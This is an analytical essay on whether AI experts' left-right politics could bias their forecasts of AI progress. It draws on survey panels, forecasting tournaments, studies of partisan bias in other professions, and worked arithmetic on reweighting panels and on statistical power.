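*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds of LEAP, in which 339 experts took part. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so it invited computer scientists with highly cited or highly rated papers, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. It also let invited experts suggest others, asking for two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. The panel consisted of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy experts.

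Murphy and colleagues weighted the experts' answers by experience, age, gender, continent, education, type of expertise, employment at a leading AI laboratory and ties to Effective Altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. They did not weight them by political party. They also checked the panel for "ideology", by which they meant ties to Effective Altruism. Of the respondents, 28% had such ties, compared with 14% of the people invited. Giving these respondents less weight made no meaningful difference to the overall results.

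That check doesn't show that people with such ties forecast like everyone else. The weighting only reduced their share of the panel from 28% to 12%, so if they had rated some development 10 percentage points more likely than other experts did, the panel's average would have fallen by only 1.6 points.

The institute did record party identification for its 1,400 public forecasters. It needed this to make the group resemble the American population, and it recruited extra Republicans over 50 because it had too few. It therefore already has the data to compare dated forecasts by party. With 500 supporters of each party, a comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.18 standard deviations. Most of these forecasters had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies, so they are probably more thoughtful about forecasting than most voters.

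The experts disagree enough for politics to play a part. A quarter of them gave a probability above 81% that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave one below 30%. For questions on which experts gave a range, Murphy and colleagues split the total variation into each expert's own uncertainty (49%) and disagreement between experts (51%). Politics could explain only some of the disagreement. If experts' positions on the left-right scale correlated with their central forecasts at r = 0.3, politics would account for 9% of the disagreement and less than 5% of the total variation.

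The share of variation due to disagreement between experts can also be larger for more distant years. In forecasts of how many American work hours generative AI will assist, disagreement made up 35% of the variation for 2025 and 47% for 2030. Influences that differ between experts could therefore affect long-range forecasts more than short-range ones.

Profession explains little of the disagreement, since differences between the four groups of experts were small and rarely statistically significant. If company engineers and policy researchers had very different politics, and politics strongly affected forecasts, the two groups' forecasts should have differed more. But a comparison of two groups of 76 people has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is about 0.45 standard deviations or larger. Politics could also divide people within one profession. The policy experts would be a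 good group to examine for this, since they include staff from AI Now, which is highly critical of the AI industry, and from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation.

In a later round of LEAP, held in April and May 2026, forecasters estimated when AGI would arrive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outdo a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance of it by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047. The paper compares the forecasts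 of experts, superforecasters and the public, but not those of people with different politics.

AI Impacts, a research group, has run a larger series of surveys since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Their combined forecasts gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the group's fourth survey, conducted in 2024, which covers when AI will reach human-level capabilities, how fast it will progress and how good or bad the consequences may be. Neither survey has a published comparison of left-wing and right-wing researchers.

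Grace and colleagues did find that, in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level machines significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. In 2016, the first group expected them in 30 years and the second in 74. The cause could be anything from the news people read to the laboratories they trained in, but the gap shows that people with the same expertise can have different expectations.

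The wording of the question also affects experts' forecasts. In 2023, researchers asked to name the year when the chance of human-level machines would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. That difference could easily be larger than any effect of party.

Pew Research Center's *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 1,013 US-based experts, drawn from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, between August and October 2024. Pew made the sample large enough to compare men with women, and found that their views of AI sometimes differed. But Murphy and colleagues point out that Pew asked for opinions about AI's impact over 20 years, not for forecasts that anyone could later check. Even a party breakdown of these experts would mostly show what effect they expect AI to have, rather than how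 fast they expect it to progress.

### How scientists and AI companies' staff donate

There is little evidence about AI researchers' own politics, but American scientists in general lean heavily towards the Democrats. *Trends in American scientists' political donations and implications for trust in science* (2022) uses federal records of political donations, which list each donor's employer and occupation. In recent years, less than 10% of the money scientists donated went to Republicans, though the split was more even before 2000. Times Higher Education's *Harris takes lion’s share of university staff campaign donations* (2024) reports that the leading donors in education, most of them university staff, gave 92.9% of their donated money to Democrats and 5.3% to Republicans in the 2023–24 election cycle.

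Many AI researchers work for companies, where the pattern may differ. Short (2024), in *Political contributions by American inventors*, matched patents to the donations of 30,603 inventors between 1980 and 2014. Democrats gained support among them, but mostly in a few regions. Transformer's *$274,451 in individual donations to AI-related political spending organizations* lists donations by Google employees, about 93% of which went to Democratic candidates. It covers only AI-related political spending, so it is a poor guide to how Google's staff lean overall.

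One donor can also distort the totals. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that 45 Anthropic employees together gave $254,000 to Alex Bores's campaign for Congress. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million, nearly 200 times as much, to two political groups, one that supports AI-friendly candidates from both parties and one that supports Trump. A count by dollars would make the staff of these two companies look strongly right-wing or simply pro-AI, depending on how the analyst classified the first group.

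Donation records also leave out people who don't give or aren't allowed to, including most foreigners. About 40% of the experts on LEAP's original list lived outside North America. Still, if AI experts lean left as heavily as other American scientists seem to, testing for a political difference will be hard. If a tenth of LEAP's 339 experts were on the right, there would be 34 people to compare with 305. The gap between the two groups' forecasts would then have to be about half a standard deviation for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

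### What divides people who disagree about AI

In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with very different views of AI risk to find out why they disagreed. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by people in Effective Altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change each other's minds.

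Neither group changed its forecast much. The median skeptic began with a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, and ended with 0.12%. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. The groups disagreed about AI's expected effect, and part of that disagreement had little to do with how soon powerful AI would arrive. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

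The institute tested four explanations. It found moderate evidence against the first, that the two sides hadn't engaged with or understood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. Differences in what they expected by 2030 explained little. Answering one of the best short-term questions found, whether independent testers would discover dangerous abilities such as avoiding shutdown, would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

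Longer-term expectations mattered more. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The fourth explanation, a difference in general worldview, also had some support. Skeptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments.

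Left-right politics was not among the four explanations, but that doesn't rule it out. The institute chose participants for their views on AI risk, and 22 people would be too few to separate the effect of politics from that of their other differences. For instance, the skeptics seemed more conscientious, and most of them had been selected for accurate forecasting.

Politics could still have influenced one of the longer-term expectations, which was how adequately society would respond to dangers from AI. The two groups disagreed about this, and a person's confidence in governments and companies is often political. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the risk. Someone who expected regulation to fail might have seen the same attention and kept their estimate the same.

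### When the whole panel is wrong

Experts can also share the same error, and then political differences between them are not the main problem. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how 169 experts and superforecasters did in a 2022 tournament, based on the 38 of its 172 questions whose answers were known by then. The table shows the probability they gave to what AI later achieved.

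| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
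| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Left-wing and right-wing forecasters both expected too little AI progress. A political bias could have caused this only if most of the panel shared it. If the left had expected too little and the right too much, their errors would have partly cancelled out.

The institute doesn't report the politics of the tournament's participants. They expected too little of AI and too much of green technology, as a left-leaning panel might. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity, for example, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. But professional enthusiasm explains the differences between the two groups at least as well as politics does. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

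LEAP's experts have since made similar errors. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% a few weeks after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together already solved 3 of them. That is a tiny sample, but the median expert had still expected the score to take five years.

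Forecasters' records in the tournament also do little to settle longer-range disagreements. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100. Similarly, a left-wing expert could predict next year's AI test scores better than a right-wing one without having a better idea of when human-level AI will arrive.

### Politics and judgement in other professions

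Whether ideology shifts forecasts is a separate question from whether it makes them less accurate. Suppose politics leads left-wing experts to predict AGI in 2045 and right-wing experts to predict it in 2035. If AGI arrives in 2040, both groups are wrong by five years, so comparing their accuracy wouldn't reveal the ten-year gap between their forecasts. If it arrives in 2030, right-wing experts are wrong by five years and left-wing experts by fifteen, but this doesn't prove that right-wing experts reason better. Their politics may just have led them to predict an earlier date, which happened to be closer.

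The psychologist Philip Tetlock, now the Forecasting Research Institute's chief scientist, measured the accuracy of experts' forecasts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over nearly two decades, he collected forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question had three possible answers, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same, and the expert gave each a probability. Tetlock collected more than 80,000 of these estimates. He checked whether events that experts called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time, and whether experts gave higher probabilities to things that happened than to things that didn't.

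The experts did poorly overall, and were less accurate than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. It made almost no difference to their accuracy whether they were on the left or right, or whether they were "boomsters" or "doomsters", Tetlock's terms for people who were hopeful or gloomy about things like economic growth and the environment. The division between boomsters and doomsters resembles arguments about AI more closely than most divisions do.

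How experts thought predicted their accuracy better than whether they were on the left or the right. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place them on a scale between two types, taken from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, while "foxes" draw on many smaller ones and change their minds more readily. Foxes were more accurate, and the worst forecasts came from hedgehogs with extreme views when they made long-range predictions about their own subject. How strongly a person held an ideology could therefore affect their accuracy, even though neither side was more accurate than the other.

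Tetlock's experts also show that people can keep their political beliefs after a forecast fails. In the early 1980s, many liberals expected Ronald Reagan's hard line to make the Soviet leadership more hostile, while many conservatives thought the Soviet system could hardly change at all. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms surprised both groups, and each soon explained them in a way that fitted its existing beliefs. Experts whose predictions failed often said that they had only got the timing wrong. Anyone who predicts AGI by a certain year can say the same if it doesn't arrive.

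In *Partisan Professionals* (2021), Elisabeth Kempf and Margarita Tsoutsoura studied whether politics shifts judgement. They matched credit rating analysts, who judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, to voter registration records. Analysts lowered companies' ratings more often when the president came from the other party. Kempf and Tsoutsoura compared analysts of different parties who covered the same company in the same quarter, so differences between companies can't explain the result. The ratings of Democratic and Republican analysts moved sharply apart after the 2016 election.

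As with the public's changing worries about AI, fixed temperament is an unlikely explanation, because the gloomier group was always the one whose party didn't hold the presidency. When two analysts rate the same company differently for reasons unrelated to the company, at least one of them has made a worse judgement than they could have, though the comparison alone doesn't show which group's ratings were more accurate.

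Economists' published results also differ with their politics. In *Political Language in Economics* (2024), Zubin Jelveh, Bruce Kogut and Suresh Naidu identified some economists' politics from their campaign donations or signatures on political petitions. They trained a model to predict those politics from phrases in the economists' papers, then used it to estimate the politics of other economists. They found that economists chose their fields partly by politics. Even economists who estimated the same quantity tended to get results that favoured their own side's policies.

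One of these quantities is how strongly high earners' reported income responds to tax, which economists call an elasticity. A standard formula for the top tax rate that raises the most money is

t = 1 / (1 + a × e)

where e is the elasticity and a describes how income is spread among the highest earners. Going from the most left-wing economists' estimates of e to the most right-wing lowers the best rate from 84% to 58%. With a at 1.5, a common figure for the United States, those rates correspond to elasticities of about 0.13 and 0.48. Both are plausible numbers, and an economist can arrive at either through a series of reasonable choices about data and method.

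Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu found a correlation between economists' politics and their results, so some economists may have formed their politics partly from what they found. The study can't show which side is more accurate, since nobody knows the true elasticity. It does show that training and peer review don't remove political differences from expert work.

### How far this carries over to AI

AI forecasters have as much room for judgement as economists do, and probably more. Someone who extends the trend in AI's test scores will expect human-level AI much sooner than someone who extends the trend in economic productivity, and there are respectable arguments for both. Forecasters may also wait decades to learn who was right. LEAP offers prizes for accuracy, which gives people a reason to report what they really expect, but it can't award one this year for a forecast about 2050.

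AI experts have no clear political motive for choosing one AGI date over another. An economist who wants higher taxes on the rich, by contrast, can cite a low elasticity to support them. An early date for AGI can be used equally well to argue for strict safety rules or for removing rules to beat China. The credit analysts also had a simple partisan cue, since supporters of the president's party tend to feel better about the economy. The parties' positions on AI are recent, and neither party has taken a position on when AGI will arrive. Kempf and Tsoutsoura's result is therefore weak evidence that Democratic and Republican AI experts give different dates now.

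If a political party made confident predictions about AI, it could influence experts as well as the public. Experts might respond more strongly because they follow the subject more closely. Politics can also affect forecasts indirectly. The pace of AI depends partly on immigration, electricity supply, trade in computer chips and regulation, and experts who dislike a president may doubt that the president's policies in these areas will work. Their forecasts could then change after an election even if they had no political feelings about AI itself.

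Tetlock's finding about thinking style may not apply as well to AI. Superforecasters tend to think like foxes, and in the 2022 tournament they did worse on AI than the experts. Their caution usually helps because most things change slowly, but it hurt when AI improved much faster than they expected. Four AI results are far too few to overturn Tetlock's conclusion. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

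LEAP could test most of this by asking its experts about their politics just once, because the institute plans to survey the same people every month for at least three years. The panel probably has few right-wing experts, so a single comparison of left and right might miss even a fairly large gap. Tracking how each person's forecasts change would be more sensitive, because it removes the fixed differences between people. If Democrats and Republicans revised their forecasts in opposite directions after a change of president, that would suggest that politics was influencing them, as with Jones's daily survey of the public. The institute could then use the questions that resolve within a year or two to check whether the experts who changed their forecasts had become less accurate.

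## What a political gap would do to an expert forecast

Nobody has published expert forecasts of AI sorted by the experts' politics, but simple arithmetic shows how much a political gap would matter if someone found one. The idea of correcting for such a gap dates back to at least October 2014, when an online reading group was discussing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In the comments on *SRG 4*, that week's post, one member asked whether people's predictions vary with their profession, age, gender or left-right politics. The member added that these traits wouldn't affect whether a prediction was true, but that anyone who found such a tendency might correct for it.

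A forecaster's politics can't make a forecast false. Whether to correct an expert forecast for politics depends on whether the aim is to describe what experts think or to predict AI progress more accurately.

### When a correction makes sense

Pollsters often correct for respondents' politics. If Democrats are keener than Republicans to answer a survey, the raw average overstates Democratic opinion, so *The Mythical Swing Voter* (2014) recommends weighting by party identification. The method, called poststratification, averages the answers within each group, then weights those averages by the groups' true sizes. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) explains that this treats the people who answered as a random sample of their group. An analyst who weights AI experts by party therefore assumes that the few conservatives who joined the panel think like those who didn't.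 *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) similarly notes that weighting removes the bias in a 2024 election survey only under assumptions of this kind.

Pollsters can weight a poll by party because they know roughly how many Democrats and Republicans there are. A panel meant to describe expert opinion could be weighted the same way if anyone knew the politics of AI experts as a whole. But most readers of a forecast want to know when AGI will arrive, and no mix of left and right is the correct one for that. If the left's forecasts happened to be better, for example, giving both sides equal weight in a mostly left-wing panel would make the average worse.

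Correcting for accuracy requires known outcomes. *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data* (2026) uses the 2020 American election results to measure how far survey answers differed from votes, then uses that difference to correct estimates for 2024.

Economic forecasts can also be checked against outcomes. Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert's *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* found that Republican-affiliated forecasters predicted growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic-affiliated ones when a Republican was president. The Republican-affiliated forecasters were also less accurate at those times. According to Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* (2025), the study covered forecasts from 1986 to 2023 and identified forecasters' politics from donations, voter registration and employment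 history. The two groups made similar predictions under Democratic presidents, and the bias hardly appeared in forecasts of inflation, unemployment or interest rates. The researchers' explanation is that growth is harder to predict, so forecasters rely more on their existing beliefs, including about how much tax cuts help.

Readers have reason to slightly lower a Republican-affiliated economist's growth forecasts under a Republican president, but not under a Democratic one, and not for inflation forecasts. Even a well-documented political bias can be this specific. AGI forecasts have no comparable track record, because AGI will arrive at most once.

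### How far the average would move

Suppose that a share p of a panel is on the left, that the left's average forecast is L and that the right's is R. The panel's mean is pL + (1 − p)R. If the left's share changes from p to q and nobody changes their forecast, the mean moves by

(q − p) × (L − R)

In the invented cases below, a panel that is 85% left is reweighted so that left and right each count for half. Each forecast is the probability that human-level AI will arrive by a fixed date.

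| Left's average | Right's average | Mean at 85% left | Mean at half and half | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 50.9% | 53% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 80% | 54.5% | 65% | 10.5 |

A 6-point gap between left and right moves the mean forecast by about 2 points, which few readers would notice. A 30-point gap moves it by about 10 points, enough to change some people's plans. But LEAP's experts differed by much more than that on whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of them put the probability above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Those figures are 51 points apart, so the 2-point shift is about 4% of the distance between them and the 10-point shift is about a fifth. Unless the political gap is very large, it matters more which experts' arguments are right than how many of the experts are left-wing.

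The formula works only for means, and LEAP reports most of its forecasts as medians. Suppose that every expert says either 30% or 70%, and that the lower figure is chosen by 60% of those on the left and 30% of those on the right. If the panel is 85% left, just over 55% of its members say 30%, so the median is 30%. If the panel is evenly split, only 45% say 30%, so the median rises to 70%, although the mean rises by only 4.2 points.

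A median can also stay the same, especially when many people give the same round number. Murphy and colleagues compared LEAP's medians before and after weighting the experts by age, employer and other traits. In each of the first three rounds, the typical expert median didn't change, but one forecast moved by 0.38 standard deviations. Finding out how politics affects a published median would require the organisers to recalculate it from the individual answers.

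### Why a lopsided panel hides a gap

Take a panel of 300 experts, with 255 on the left and 45 on the right, and suppose that forecasts within each group have a standard deviation of 30 points. The 95% margin on the difference between the two averages is

1.96 × 30 × √(1/255 + 1/45) ≈ 9.5 points

either way. If the true gap were 6 points, an analyst would have only about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The likeliest report would be that politics made no significant difference, and many readers would take it to mean that politics made none.

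Recruiting more experts from the same places would hardly help. Even with an unlimited number of people on the left, the margin would fall only to 8.8 points if there were still 45 on the right. An evenly split panel of 300 would reduce it to 6.8. The organisers would need about 1,540 experts, about 230 of them on the right, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point gap with the 85:15 split.

*balance* (2023), which describes a software package for weighting surveys, warns that reweighting can give a group with very few respondents very large weights, which makes the results more variable. In the panel of 300, reweighting to half and half would count each person on the right 5.7 times as heavily as each person on the left. The margin on the panel's mean would grow from 3.4 to 4.8 points, the same as for an equally weighted panel of 153 people. Even if half and half were the right target,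 reweighting would reduce the typical error only if the true gap were more than about 5 points, and the panel can't measure the gap precisely enough to show whether it is.

A reported political gap can also be unreliable when the sample has few people on one side. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) analysed an experiment in which 71 teams of researchers, who had already stated their views on immigration laws, used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. With controls for academic discipline and other traits, pro-immigration teams found more positive effects than anti-immigration teams. But only nine teams were anti-immigration, which Borjas and Breznau acknowledged was too few for a well-powered test.

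Auspurg and Brüderl argue in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* that a coding error excluded four teams whose results contradicted the ideological pattern. When they corrected it, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. A blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, reports that 81 of the 84 models they tried showed no significant effect. A result that depended on 45 conservative AI experts could be equally sensitive to how an analyst classified a few of them.

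### What a gap would not prove

Even if left and right gave identical forecasts on a large, well-balanced panel, both could be wrong, as experts and superforecasters were about AI in the 2022 tournament. If both put the chance of some development at 40% when the evidence justified 70%, reweighting the panel by politics would not reduce the 30-point error. The broad agreement between professions in LEAP, such as computer scientists and economists, likewise doesn't show that their forecasts are right.

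If left and right did differ, neither the gap nor a single outcome would show which side had reasoned better. Kay and colleagues could compare accuracy because growth forecasts can be checked against results repeatedly.

Expecting AI to take jobs soon could also move people to the left, so a political gap would not show that politics had caused the difference in forecasts. If this had happened to many experts, those on the right would be there partly because they expect slow progress. Giving them extra weight would then favour the slower forecast while appearing only to balance the panel. Borjas and Breznau say that academic discipline could influence both researchers' politics and their results, and note that their researchers' ideology was not randomly assigned.

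Someone's politics are a weak reason to discount their forecast. Among Tetlock's political experts, being on the left or right made almost no difference to accuracy. A record of past forecasts is a better guide, provided the scoring rewards honesty. LEAP bases its accuracy prizes on proper scoring rules, under which people do best on average by stating what they believe. The best-known such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better.

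If a forecaster believes some AI development has a 70% chance of happening, reporting 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Reporting 90% to help a political cause gives 0.25. The exaggeration worsens the score only slightly on one question, but a habit of exaggerating would show up over many.

Even a good forecasting record doesn't settle how fast AI will progress, because the more accurate forecasters in LEAP's public sample didn't consistently predict faster or slower progress than the less accurate ones. Murphy and colleagues had earlier scores for 832 of these forecasters, from 24 questions about events less than six months away. The more accurate half predicted less AI progress than the other half in 28% of comparisons and more in 22%, with no detectable difference in the rest.

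### Money, careers and colleagues

Financial interest is another possible source of bias, and it gives clearer grounds for caution than politics because it suggests which way a forecast might be skewed. *Experts' earning forecasts*, a study of stock analysts, found that they persistently overestimated companies' profits, by around 10% even a month before the companies announced them. One explanation given in the study is that analysts' employers benefit from rising markets. AI company staff who own shares similarly stand to gain when people expect fast progress, whereas a left-wing or right-wing expert could have political reasons to predict either faster or slower progress.

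LEAP's industry staff nevertheless didn't differ systematically from its other experts. This is only mildly reassuring, because people at the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. If they put the chance of some development 20 percentage points higher than everyone else, their low share would make the raw average 2 points lower than it should be, by the same formula as for politics. Employees of these laboratories may also know about systems that the public hasn't seen, so a reader who discounted their forecasts because of their company stock could lose the best information on the panel.

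People choose their fields, which could bias a whole panel in one direction. Someone who thinks AI will soon transform the world has more reason to study it, and perhaps to answer a survey about it, than someone who finds it dull. Murphy and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which specialists in theoretical AI were more likely both to respond and to worry about AI's effects.

Selection also affects which predictions people remember. When the 2014 reading group discussed AI experts' poor record, one reply in *SRG 4* pointed out that the known public predictions from before 1980 had been too early. But a 1970s survey of about ten times as many people suggested that most computer scientists hadn't expected human-level AI by 2014. The experts' reputation for being too optimistic may have come mainly from the few who made public predictions.

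Shared social circles may be the biggest problem for a large panel. Experts who read the same newsletters, attend the same conferences and respect the same few people will tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of n experts all correlate with one another at r, their average is about as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent experts. With 300 experts and a correlation of only 0.1, the result is fewer than 10. Murphy and colleagues note that the usual case for averaging many opinions assumes independent, unbiased judgements. Shared politics could contribute to this problem, but so could a shared employer or university, and a politically balanced panel of old classmates might still have very few independent opinions.

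### What to ask about a panel

A reader can calculate how large a political gap would have to be to change a decision, without knowing the actual gap. Suppose a panel is 85% left and 15% right, its mean forecast is a 50% chance of AGI by some date, and the reader would change a plan only if the forecast were 60%. Reweighting the panel to half left and half right would raise the mean to 60% only if the right's mean forecast were about 29 points higher than the left's (10 divided by 0.35, the change in each side's share). A reader who finds such a large gap implausible can stop worrying about the panel's politics, at least for that decision. The calculation doesn't work if the published figure is a median.

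If a gap that large seems possible, the next question is whether the organisers recorded the experts' politics and how many people were in the smaller group. A report of "no significant difference" means little without the margin of error. It also helps to know who declined the invitation, how many of the experts work for companies that profit from AI, and how many joined because another expert recommended them.

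It would also help to check the panel's past forecasts, especially whether they were too high or too low. If the same experts had underestimated AI progress on dozens of resolved questions, a reader would have grounds for raising their next short-range forecast, whatever their politics. It would be much harder to justify raising their 2050 forecast by the same amount.
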